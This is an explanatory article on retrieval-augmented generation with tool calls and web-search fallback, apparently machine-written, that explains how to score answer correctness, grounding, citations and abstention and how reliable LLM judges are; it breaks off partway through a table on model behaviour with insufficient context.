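# Retrieval-augmented generation with tool calls and web-search fallback: effects on answer accuracy and grounding

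## What is retrieval-augmented generation with tool calls and a web fallback?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model. A search program first fetches passages from a collection of documents, called the knowledge base, and the model then writes its answer from them. The knowledge base might be a company's product manuals, a hospital's guidelines or a copy of Wikipedia.

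The method exists because training fixes the information a model contains. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as examples of what may be missing. Further training could add this material, but it requires the model's weights, which makers of closed models don't release, and it tends to damage the model's existing abilities. Putting the text in the prompt when the question arrives avoids both problems.

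Knowledge bases leave things out and become outdated, so many systems search the live web when the knowledge base doesn't supply the answer. This is called a web fallback. The web has answers that the knowledge base lacks, but it also has many outdated and incorrect pages, so searching it can replace an "I don't know" with either a correct answer or a wrong one that includes a citation.

### How a basic pipeline answers a question

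Before a user asks a question, software extracts the text from the source files, splits it into passages, and runs each passage through an embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores the passages with their vectors. When a question comes in, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, the database returns the few passages with the closest vectors, and the program adds them to the prompt beside the question. The language model then writes an answer from this prompt. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, points out that the language model plays no part in this search.

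The term "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For a question x, they ranked each passage z by the inner product d(z) · q(x) of the passage vector and the question vector, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. During training they kept the top five or ten passages. Their generator read each passage separately and combined the resulting probabilities, whereas most current systems put all the retrieved passages into one prompt.

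Lewis and colleagues also tested whether they could update the system by swapping its documents. They asked it who held 82 world leadership posts, such as president of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the system got 70% of the 2016 leaders right, and with a 2018 copy it got 68% of the 2018 leaders right. When the years did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. A major convenience of the method is that the system can be updated without retraining the model, but an old knowledge base also produces old answers.

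Most refinements since then have been to the search. Keyword search finds exact strings such as product codes and proper names, while vector search finds paraphrases. Tang and colleagues explain that many systems run both and merge the rankings because the two methods fail in different cases. A second model may then reorder the results before the best few go into the prompt.

Retrieval alone does not show whether the knowledge base contains the answer. A search for the five nearest passages returns five even if none is close to the query. The search can also miss a passage that is there. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a test from the public wiki of the video game Minecraft, with 700 questions that could be answered from the wiki's older pages. A combined keyword and vector search returned the passage each question was based on among its top five results 91.0%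 of the time. In the other 9% of cases, the knowledge base held the passage but the model did not receive it, so the model could not distinguish the failed search from a gap in the knowledge base.

### Tool calls and the agent loop

A language model produces text and can do nothing else. To let it search, a developer gives it tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the exchange:

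1. The application sends the model the user's question, together with a description of each available tool and the inputs it takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, for instance a search tool and the words to search for.
3. The application runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation.
4. The application sends the longer conversation back to the model, which either makes another call or writes its final answer.

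Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model stops calling tools. A language model running in this loop is an agent. For web search, the provider often runs the loop on its own servers, so one request from the application can trigger several searches before any reply comes back. Anthropic limits the number of rounds and pauses the turn when the model reaches the limit.

Tang and colleagues distinguish pipelines from agents by who controls the order of steps. In a pipeline, the designer sets the order in advance, including any loops, whereas in an agent the model chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. A program written to always search three times is therefore a pipeline, even though it searches repeatedly.

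### Three ways to add the web

An invented case shows how the designs differ. A company sells a garden pump, the Ardle 3, and runs a help assistant whose knowledge base is the pump's manual. A customer asks how long the warranty lasts. The manual covers installation, cleaning and winter storage but not the warranty. The company's website lists the warranty as five years, which was raised from three last spring, but some retailers' pages still list three.

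With a **fixed trigger after retrieval**, the assistant searches the manual first, and a rule, a score or a model then determines whether that search has failed. deepset's *Building an Agentic RAG with Fallback to Websearch*, a tutorial for the company's Haystack software, has about the simplest version. The model is prompted to reply "no_answer" if the documents do not contain the answer. If the code finds that string in the reply, it sends the user's original question to a web search engine, and the model is prompted again to answer from the web results and indicate that it did so. For the Ardle 3, the manual search might return a passage on what to do when the pump stops. The model replies "no_answer", the web search finds the company's warranty page, and the customer reads "five years, according to the manufacturer's website".

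deepset calls this agentic, though by Tang and colleagues' test it is mostly a pipeline. The model judges whether the passages suffice, and the developer has fixed everything that follows. Other triggers replace the keyword with a separate grading model, as Corrective RAG, a 2024 method, does. Whatever the trigger, it can err both ways. If the model fills the gap from memory ("pumps like this usually carry two years"), its reply lacks the keyword and the web search never runs. If the manual does contain the answer and the search misses it, the assistant goes to the web for something it already had.

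An **agent that chooses among tools** has one tool that searches the manual and another that searches the web. It might look for "Ardle 3 warranty" in the manual, find nothing, try "guarantee period", find nothing again, and turn to the web. OpenAI's web search tool for developers lets the company's reasoning models search, open a page, and look for text within it, so the agent can open the manufacturer's page, see when the term changed, and work out why a retailer gives three years. A fixed pipeline that only pastes in search results can't follow up in this way.

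However, the agent is not required to work this carefully. According to OpenAI's documentation, the model can choose whether to search. An agent might skip the manual, give up after one failed search, or answer without searching. *Knowledge-as-Skill* (Wu, 2026) describes another problem with the usual kind of search tool. The agent enters keywords and gets passages back without seeing the collection as a whole, so it cannot easily tell whether a fact is absent or the query was badly worded. It therefore has to guess how many rewordings to try before concluding that the manual has no warranty terms.

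**Both sources every time.** The assistant can also search both the manual and the web for every question, then rank all the results together. Microsoft's Azure AI Search supports this. A developer can list Bing web results as a source beside a company's indexed documents and mark a source so that the service queries it every time. At the lowest effort setting, the service queries every listed source without asking a language model to plan the search. At higher settings, a model can pick the sources, as in the second design. For the Ardle 3, the system ranks the passage on pump failures, the manufacturer's warranty page and two retailers' pages together to decide which go into the prompt. The web is no longer strictly a fallback, since the system searches it even when the manual has the answer.

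The argument for searching every source at once is that nobody has to predict where the answer is. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RealRoute* that when a model picks one source before searching, a wrong pick keeps the evidence out of the prompt. With GPT-4o and two closely related Wikipedia collections, searching both raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 49.3% to 53.7%, and the prompts got shorter. With three dissimilar collections, the share rose only from 52.3% to 53.0% and prompts grew by about a third. With four, the share did not change. These were all fixed collections, so results on the live web could be better or worse. Speed is a smaller concern, because parallel searches take only as long as the slowest one (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). A bigger drawback is that even when the manual answers a question well, the model now reads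 that answer with web pages mixed in.

### Knowledge gaps and unanswerable questions

The warranty question is a knowledge gap because the knowledge base lacks the answer, but the web may have it. Other questions are unanswerable as asked, and searching more sources will not change that. For example, a customer might ask on what date the company will stop making the Ardle 3 when the company has not decided, or how to replace the pump's solar panel when the pump has no solar panel.

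For a knowledge gap such as the missing warranty term, an assistant confined to the manual should say that the manual doesn't give it, while one with web access should find the manufacturer's page, answer from it and name it. For an unanswerable question such as the one about the solar panel, both assistants should decline to answer and explain why, correcting the customer's assumption if the evidence supports the correction. One difficulty with web access is that a search for solar panels on pumps will return pages about other companies' solar pumps.

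An assistant needs more evidence to correct a user's assumption than to say that its text doesn't cover something. Thakur and colleagues gave models a copy of the Minecraft wiki that stopped in March 2025, then asked about things from later pages. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides, and the correct answer is 4. Gemma 4 31B replied that its text did not contain the answer and listed the kinds of horse armor it did cover. Qwen3 32B replied that no such item exists and that it would therefore provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, working without any retrieved text, made up the answer 8. Thakur and colleagues count only Gemma's reply as right, because an item's absence from an old copy of a wiki does not show that the item does not exist. Similarly, an assistant that has read only the Ardle 3's manual can say that the manual does not mention a solar kit, but cannot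 rule out that the company released one last month.

Papers use "unanswerable" both for questions the knowledge base can't answer and for questions no source can answer, which causes confusion. Thakur and colleagues apply it to all 300 of their questions about later additions to the game, though the answers are on the public wiki. *Orbit AI* (Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues, 2026), a test of a workplace assistant, uses it for questions whose answers are missing from an invented company's documents, task list and chat messages. *AbstentionBench* (2025) covers questions that models should decline, including questions with no agreed answer, questions with a false premise, and "stale" questions about events after the model's training. A web search could often settle the stale ones, but the grouping makes sense for a model with no search tool. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language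 Models* (2026), which studies models with search, keeps closer to the second meaning, with unsolvable problems, uncertain predictions, false premises and questions too vague to answer. The difference matters for scoring because a refusal that earns full marks when the knowledge base is the only permitted source may be a failure once the web is available.

### Correct, grounded, or neither

Researchers judge answers on three properties. Correctness is agreement with the reference answer, wherever the model got it. Grounding, which many papers call faithfulness, is the degree to which the text shown to the model supports the claims in its answer. Abstention is declining to answer, or saying that the evidence does not settle the question. The first two often come together, and the warranty question shows how they come apart:

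| Text the model was shown | Reply | Correct? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's current page | Five years | Yes | Yes |
| Manual passages with no warranty term | Five years, from memory | Yes | No |
| Retailer's outdated page | Three years | No | Yes |
| Manual passages with no warranty term | Two years, a guess | No | No |
| Manual passages with no warranty term | The manual does not give the term | No answer given | Yes |

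The outcome in the second row has occurred since the method was introduced. Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered 11.8% of questions correctly on one benchmark even when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Clues in the passages may account for some of those answers, and the rest must have come from the model's training. The customer with the Ardle 3 would be happy with such an answer but could not check it. When what the model learned in training is wrong, answering from it produces the outcome in the fourth row.

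A web fallback makes the third row a practical concern. An assistant that reads only the manufacturer's manual rarely retrieves a retailer's outdated page, but one that searches the web often does, and it can faithfully repeat the outdated information and link to the page.

The last row complicates scoring, because a refusal makes no unsupported claim. *MAM-AI* (2026), an evaluation of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, counts an answer as unfaithful if it contradicts the source text or adds a clinical claim that the text does not support. Omissions and refusals do not count. Gupta and colleagues likewise accept that a reply can be faithful but incorrect if it says it lacks evidence for a question that has an answer. An assistant could therefore score perfectly on grounding by refusing every question, even though it would help no one.

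## How are correctness and grounding scored?

Correctness is the easiest of the three properties to score because it requires only the question, the system's answer and a checked reference answer. Scoring grounding also requires a record of the text the model received, and scoring abstention requires a rule for what counts as declining to answer. Grading every answer by hand is slow and expensive, so most evaluations use a simple program or a second language model, though both make mistakes.

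### Comparing an answer with the reference

The oldest automatic method is string matching. Under exact match, an answer scores 1 if its words are the same as the reference answer's and 0 otherwise, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

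Suppose the reference answer for the Ardle 3 warranty is "five years" and the assistant replies "five years, according to the manufacturer's website". The reply is correct but scores 0 on exact match and 0.44 on F1, because only two of its seven words are in the reference. A system that tells users when it has used the web writes longer replies, so string matching can show a drop in accuracy when there is none.

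Exact matching can also reject correct answers that use a different form of a name. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", which a model may correctly answer with "the FBI" or "F.B.I." Accepting any reply that contains the reference reduces these errors but lets through some wrong answers, such as "the warranty is three years, not five years" when the reference is "five years".

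Exact match can miss most correct answers. In *Inside-Out* (2025), for one type of question, 669 answers matched the reference exactly, and a language model accepted another 2,887 that did not. The researchers checked 135 of those by hand and found 129 correct, so exact match would have recognized only about a fifth of the correct answers. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) reports a gap of up to 81.9 percentage points between exact match and a model's verdicts, and a comparison with human labels showed that exact match was the inaccurate measure. String matching is better for ranking systems when the answers are short. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, word-overlap scores for whole systems correlated above 0.85 with human ratings, probably because so many of the answers were names.

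Most current evaluations use a language model, called a judge, to grade each answer against the question and a reference answer. A common set of labels is correct, incorrect and not attempted. The grading prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* gives the judge examples of each label. One example of "not attempted" is a reply saying that the model cannot answer without researching the web.

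Some judges give partial credit. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that asks a model twice how well an answer matches the reference, swapping the order of the two texts the second time because models can favor a text for its position. Each verdict is 0 (no match), 2 (partial match) or 4 (exact match). The score is the average of the two verdicts divided by 4, so verdicts of 4 and 2 give 0.75.

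### Giving credit for "I don't know"

If a system answers C of N questions correctly, answers W wrongly and declines A, its accuracy is C/N, its error rate is W/N and its abstention rate is A/N. Its accuracy on attempted questions is C/(C + W). Plain accuracy scores refusals and wrong answers as zero, so guessing instead of declining can raise it but never lower it.

The Comprehensive RAG Benchmark changes this by making wrong answers cost something. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *CRAG – Comprehensive RAG Benchmark*, collected 4,409 questions on finance, sports, music, films and general topics, along with saved web pages for each. Human graders give a perfect answer 1 point, an acceptable answer with minor errors 0.5, a missing answer 0 and an incorrect answer −1. "Missing" covers "I don't know", an empty reply and a request to clarify the question. The average over all questions is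 the system's truthfulness. An automatic version merges perfect and acceptable answers, which makes the formula:

truthfulness = (C − W) / N

Two invented systems that each answer 100 questions show the effect. The last row uses a harsher penalty of four points per wrong answer.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 50 |
| Abstained | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
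| Accuracy on attempted questions | 67% | 83% |
| Truthfulness (a wrong answer costs 1) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 4 | −0.60 | 0.10 |

System A gives more correct answers than System B but has a lower truthfulness score. It attempts 30 more questions, which adds 10 correct answers and 20 wrong ones.

The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on the harm it does. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) writes this penalty as k, so the score becomes (C − kW) / N. If a system has probability p of being right, answering scores p − k(1 − p) on average and abstaining scores 0. Answering therefore scores at least as well as abstaining only when p is at least k/(k + 1), which is 50% for the Comprehensive RAG Benchmark's penalty of 1 and 80% for a penalty of 4. Systems A and B tie at k = 0.5, and B scores higher at any larger penalty.

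Rankings of real products also change with the penalty k. Do Rosario and colleagues tested three commercial RAG products on the same 1,000 documents. Google's product fell from second at k = 1 to last at k = 9 because it almost never declined to answer. OpenAI's came first at every penalty they tried. The third product belongs to CustomGPT.ai, where all three authors work.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, giving GPT-4 Turbo web pages raised its accuracy from 33.5% to 35.9%, but also raised its share of wrong answers from 13.5% to 28.2%, so its truthfulness fell from 20.0% to 7.7%. Accuracy alone would make the web pages look helpful. Among finished products from 2024, ChatGPT Plus gave a perfect or acceptable answer to 73.1% of questions and Meta's own product to 62.2%, but their truthfulness was almost identical (41.5% and 41.4%) because ChatGPT Plus was wrong more often.

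A scoring rule like this also changes the systems people build. The 2024 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, used the benchmark with 1, 0, −1 scoring. *WeKnow-RAG* (Xie, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry that placed third in one of the competition's tasks. The model rated its confidence in each answer as high, medium or low, and the system replaced any answer below a set level with "I don't know".

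A zero for abstaining is a poor fit for unanswerable questions, where declining deserves full marks. Evaluations that include such questions need two abstention rates. On answerable questions the rate shows how often the system gives up needlessly, and on unanswerable ones it shows how often the system gets it right. (A further measure, tokens per correctness, brings in the cost of searching and comes up in a later section.)

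Questions the documents can't answer need a separate scoring rule, which depends on what the system is allowed to read. Do Rosario and colleagues found that their documents lacked the answers to 18 of the 1,000 questions and kept those questions as a test. They deducted four points for any answer, even a correct one, because the products were supposed to answer from the documents. Google's product answered in 53 of 54 trials and was factually right in 33. The penalty is reasonable for an assistant that may use only its documents, but an assistant with a web fallback should answer those 18 questions and would be penalized for doing so.

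### Splitting an answer into claims

An answer can mix supported and unsupported statements, so most grounding scores work claim by claim. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, set out the best-known procedure, usually written RAGAS:

1. A language model splits the answer into short, separate statements.
2. The model reads the retrieved text and decides, for each statement, whether the text supports it.
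3. The score, which RAGAS calls faithfulness, is the number of supported statements divided by the number of all statements.

No reference answer is necessary, which makes the method convenient for companies that have thousands of customer questions and no answer key.

Suppose the assistant has fetched the manufacturer's warranty page and makes five claims about the Ardle 3: the warranty lasts five years, the company raised it from three last spring, cover starts on the date of purchase, the customer must keep the receipt, and the warranty includes frost damage. The page supports the first four but does not mention frost, so the grounding score is 4/5 = 0.8.

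All claims count equally, so an unsupported promise about frost damage, which a customer might rely on, lowers the score as much as a harmless unsupported detail would. The score also depends on how the judge splits the answer into claims. If it treats the purchase date and the receipt as one claim, the same answer scores 3/4 = 0.75.

If the assistant instead repeats a retailer's outdated page and says that the warranty lasts three years from the date of purchase, the page supports both claims and grounding is 2/2 = 1.0. The answer is still wrong, so correctness has to be scored as well.

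Some tools use a weaker definition that counts an answer as faithful if nothing in it contradicts the text. In the warranty example, the frost claim would then pass and the score would rise to 1.0. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used such a tool, DeepEval, and found faithfulness between 0.893 and 0.902 for systems that retrieved passages. A model that received no passages scored 0.978, because there was nothing for it to contradict. Under the RAGAS formula, the same answers would have scored near zero because they had no supporting text. Two papers that report "faithfulness" may therefore be measuring different things.

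*ragR* (2026) points out that a refusal has no statements to check. The RAGAS formula then divides zero by zero, so the software needs a rule for scoring refusals. Suppose a system refuses 40 of 100 questions and averages 0.8 on the other 60. Its average grounding score is 0.80 if refusals are left out, 0.88 if each counts as 1, and 0.48 if each counts as 0. Evaluation reports should state which rule was used and give the refusal rate next to the score.

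### Why a fallback makes grounding scores hard to compare

A web fallback changes the text that grounding is measured against. For example, the reply "five years" to a question about the Ardle 3's warranty scores 0 against the manual and 1 against the manufacturer's warranty page. If an evaluation logs only the manual passages, its judge will mark well-sourced web answers as unsupported, so the judge should receive all the text the model received. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), an evaluation of a policy assistant for students, gave its judge the same retrieved passages as the assistant.

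Even with complete logs, a before-and-after comparison can be misleading because the fallback also changes which questions get an answer. For example, an assistant might answer 70 of 100 questions from the manual with an average grounding score of 0.9 and refuse the other 30, which aren't scored. After the developer adds a fallback, it answers those 30 from the web with an average score of 0.7. Overall grounding falls from 0.90 to 0.84, although the original 70 answers haven't changed and 30 more customers get a reply. The average could also rise for a bad reason, if the assistant replaced careful refusals with answers that faithfully copied retailers' outdated pages.

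A report is more informative if it scores answers from the knowledge base and answers from the web separately, and gives the number of answers and their correctness for each group. Correctness can be compared directly across configurations as long as the questions and reference answers stay the same. Grounding can be compared directly only if the judge checks each answer against the text retrieved for it. Even then, a score against a short, carefully edited manual means something different from a score against five pages of search results.

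### Citation precision and recall

RAGAS checks whether a claim is supported anywhere in the retrieved text. A user who clicks a link needs a stricter check, that the linked page supports the sentence it is cited for. An answer can be fully grounded but badly cited, for example if the evidence is in the second passage and the link points to the fourth.

The standard measures come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, give a sentence and its cited passage 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. They then calculate:

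- citation precision = total points / number of sentence–citation pairs
- citation recall = total points / number of sentences in the answer

In one worked example, an answer has three sentences. A passage partly supports the first, another fully supports the second, and the third has no citation. Precision is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and recall is (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. Precision falls when a system adds irrelevant citations, and recall falls when it leaves sentences uncited. One GPT-4o entry in the 2024 contest scored 0.698 on precision and 0.445 on recall, which implies that roughly a third of its sentences had no citation.

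To save money, the 2024 assessors checked only the first passage cited for each sentence, and the 2025 contest did the same. As a result, precision and recall are equal whenever every sentence has a citation, and extra citations do not lower the score. Neither measure tests whether the cited page is accurate.

### How well do automatic judges agree with people?

Nearly all of these scores now depend on a language model's verdicts, so researchers check the verdicts against human ones. The simplest check is raw agreement, the share of items that both label the same way, but a useless model can score well on it. If a text supports 95 of 100 claims, a model that marks every claim as supported agrees with a careful person 95% of the time but catches none of the five unsupported claims.

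Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that approves everything, since p and e are both 0.95 in that case.

**Correctness.** On short factual answers, good model judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. Han and colleagues compared 54 models with three trained annotators on 1,994 answers. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801, and 27 of the models either fell within the annotators' normal range or agreed with them more closely. Han and colleagues warn against relying on correlation to check a judge, because a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low can still correlate almost perfectly with people.

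In 2026 studies, how well the judge agreed with people depended heavily on the type of answer. In *ListQA* (2026), where answers are lists of facts, the judge agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 items (kappa 0.793). On legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), agreement was 88.3%. The judge rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted one that people rejected in only 0.9%, so it put accuracy at 62% when human graders put it at 72%. The judge in *Unjamming Deferrals*, GPT-5.4, was more lenient than the human raters. On a scale from 0 to 2, its average score for correctness was 1.44 and theirs was 1.24, and kappa was only 0.144. This was a small study of a small model's answers, but it suggests that a strong judge can do badly on loosely worded questions about rules.

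Agreement among judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Do Rosario and colleagues used three judges from different companies, which were unanimous on 98.9% of answers. When a usage limit made one judge unavailable for part of a run, the resulting tie-breaks went against one vendor's product. Restoring the missing votes changed 12 grades, 10 in that product's favor. That product was the researchers' own, which is a reason for caution, but they released every vote so that others can check.

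Grounding is harder to judge than correctness, and raw agreement between a judge and human annotators is a poor guide. *ragR* compared a RAGAS-style judge with two annotators on 383 statements from answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Raw agreement was between 90% and 93%, but kappa was only 0.257, −0.010 and 0.303 for the three documents. The paper attributes the low kappa values to nearly all the statements being supported, which makes kappa depend on a few items. Agreement was very strong by another measure that is less sensitive to this imbalance.

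That defense is only partial, because the two annotators labeled the same lopsided set of statements and still reached kappas of 0.604 to 0.749 with each other. They largely agreed on which statements lacked support, while the judge mostly picked different ones. This judge (GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model) was therefore good enough to estimate an average but not to flag individual unsupported statements, which is the purpose of a grounding score. The study also left out questions that the documents could not answer, which are the ones a web-search fallback is meant to handle.

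Newer judges do better on short claims. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested three of them on 101 claims, about half of them unsupported, so a judge could not score well by approving everything. The judges agreed with the annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of claims. Gemini 3 Flash caught all 46 unsupported claims, and GPT-5.2 missed one. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in models with search, even GPT-4o mini reached kappas of 0.788 to 0.879 against the majority vote of three annotators.

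Agreement was lower for long research reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), the judge and the researchers gave the same verdict on full support for 69% of claims, and the same verdict on the cited source for 75% of citations. In 85% of the disagreements about claims, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher did not. Excluding one system whose claims the experts found confusing raised the two agreement rates to 75% and 81%.

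The human labels contain errors as well. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues had NIST assessors grade 6,742 sentence–passage pairs without help and compared their grades with GPT-4o's. On a three-level scale, the two gave the same grade to 56% of pairs. GPT-4o graded 18% of pairs as unsupported, while the assessors graded 35% as unsupported. When a second group of assessors saw GPT-4o's grade first, agreement rose to 72%, though some of that rise may come from assessors deferring to GPT-4o.

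The researchers asked an independent person to regrade a sample of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessors. On the pairs that assessors had graded without help, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. Assessors had missed evidence in the middle of long passages and sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o tended to overlook the end of a sentence and to give partial credit when only the theme matched.

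Judges are more dependable for ranking whole systems than for grading single answers. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked the 2024 contest's entries much as the assessors did (a rank correlation above 0.79, where 1 means identical order). *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, and again the scores scattered widely on individual questions.

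A judge can therefore help decide which of two web-fallback designs is better on a few hundred questions, provided the judge stays the same throughout. Changing the judge could by itself produce a difference of two or three points. Using the same judge to block individual replies before they reach a customer is much riskier.

### Labeling refusals the same way everywhere

A fallback mostly acts on questions that the system would otherwise refuse, so a comparison with and without it depends on how refusals are labeled. Suppose an assistant limited to its knowledge base gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. With a web fallback it gets 65 right and 20 wrong, and declines 15. The error rate then depends on the rule:

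| How refusals count | Error rate, knowledge base only | Error rate, with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| As a separate label in both | 10% | 20% |
| As wrong in both | 50% | 35% |
| As wrong without the fallback, separate with it | 50% | 20% |

Errors double in the first row and fall by 15 points in the second. Either rule is defensible if the report states which one it uses. In the third row errors fall by 30 points, but half of that drop comes from the change of label. With refusals scored as zero in both, truthfulness rises only from 0.40 to 0.45. A 50-query test of automatic switching, covered in a later section, has this kind of inconsistency.

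The mismatch is easy to create by accident. In the deepset design, a knowledge-base-only system might return the keyword "no_answer", which the developer's code counts as a refusal, while the version with a fallback writes "I could not find this on the web", which goes to a judge. If the judge's prompt allows only "correct" and "incorrect", the judge has to mark that sentence incorrect. Do Rosario and colleagues found a similar bug in a trial run: the model meant to detect abstentions was failing silently, and the backup rule would have scored every abstention as a wrong answer.

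Technical failures also need a common scoring rule. Yang and colleagues give an empty reply zero points, the same as "I don't know", whereas Do Rosario and colleagues remove it from the sample. Web searches time out more often than searches of a local database, so the choice of rule could favor one configuration.

The hardest replies to label are half refusals, such as "The manual doesn't give the warranty, but pumps like this usually carry two years." A customer would probably come away believing two years, so it makes sense to grade the reply as an attempt, but judges may label it a refusal. *Over-Searching* compared a person's labels with a judge's on the same 100 replies to unanswerable questions. They disagreed on 16, and in 10 of those only the judge labeled the reply an abstention. Under the Comprehensive RAG Benchmark's scoring, each such error turns a −1 into a 0, which favors whichever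 configuration hedges more. Evaluators can correct for this by using the same labeling prompt for every configuration and then reading a sample of the supposed refusals from each by hand.

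## What does a model do when the knowledge base lacks the answer?

A web fallback can start only after some part of the system recognizes that the knowledge base has failed to supply the answer. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 show that models are unreliable at recognizing this, even though they read the retrieved passages. Many guess from irrelevant passages, and some of the strongest models answer from memory. This is partly because an ordinary search tool does not indicate when information is missing.

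### Why a failed search looks like a successful one

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, point out that a semantic search always returns its closest passages, so it never reports a miss the way a web cache does when it has no copy of a requested page. A question about the Ardle 3's warranty therefore brings back five passages on installing, cleaning and storing the pump, which concern the right product and arrive in the same format as a successful result. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) adds that such searches rarely report their recall, the share of the relevant material they found, so an agent "cannot know what it did not see".

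Searching again doesn't establish that the knowledge base lacks the answer, because, as Wu observed, an agent can't easily tell a missing fact from a badly worded query. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents miss evidence that is there. It tested six agents on 830 hard questions, using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents in which people had marked the ones containing each answer. For five of the six agents, between 51.6% and 64.1% of the errors came from runs that never retrieved any of the marked documents. Searching more did not guarantee better accuracy. The most accurate agent made a median of 14 searches per question and got 74.1% right, while the least accurate made 33 and got 38.0% right.

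These questions were much harder than a warranty lookup, so a help assistant should have a lower miss rate. Still, a run of failed searches is weak evidence that the knowledge base lacks the answer. An agent that turns to the web after its third attempt may be doing so because its own queries were bad.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of when retrieved passages are adequate. A question Q with retrieved text C has sufficient context if and only if there is an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given what C contains. "Plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a place when the question asks where somebody was born.

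*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference between sufficient and insufficient context with the question of which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "404" web error its name. A passage saying that the room was at CERN is sufficient. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server can't find a page is on topic but doesn't answer the question.

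The definition of sufficient context doesn't require a reference answer, so a running system can apply it to questions nobody has answered yet. But context can be sufficient and still be false. For example, a retailer's outdated page giving a three-year warranty is sufficient context for the Ardle 3 question because it supports a definite answer, even though that answer is wrong.

Joren and colleagues also set rules for harder cases:

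- **Several steps.** The model may combine facts in the text but may not supply a missing link. "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't show where Bob was born.
- **Ambiguity.** "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it does.
- **Contradiction.** Text that conflicts with itself is insufficient unless it also gives a way to choose. Search results with both "five years" and "three years" for the pump would fail unless one page showed which term was current.

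### How often is the context insufficient?

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and texts, 63 as sufficient and 52 as insufficient. They made the set difficult on purpose, so the insufficient texts often named the people or places in the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human labels on 93.0% of the pairs, and on 87.0% without the example. Checking whether the text contained the reference answer agreed with the labels on 80.9%, but that method requires having a reference answer.

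With only 115 cases, the 93% could easily be off by five points. It also depends on how subtle the gaps are. Chen and colleagues built pairs of texts, one that supported an answer and one that lacked something needed for it, and tried to remove giveaways such as the number of passages. A frontier model asked to judge sufficiency ranked the better text higher 78.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 93% and 78.4% measure different things, but the later test suggests that 93% is near the top of what to expect.

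Joren and colleagues then ran their rater on three benchmarks. In Musique, whose questions require two to four linked facts, the context was insufficient for 55.4% of questions, even though the benchmark supplies 20 text snippets with each one. The figure was about 56% for HotpotQA, which also has multi-step questions, and 22.6% for FreshQA, for which people had picked the web pages. Some apparent reasoning errors on these benchmarks are therefore due to missing evidence.

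### What 2024 models did with insufficient context

The table shows what four models did with the 52 texts that people had labeled insufficient. All four models have since had several successors, so the rates are historical. Because there are only 52 texts, each one changes a model's rate by almost two percentage points.

| Model | Declined | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 15% | 23% |
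| Gemma 2 27B | 56% | 35% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | 37% | 10% |
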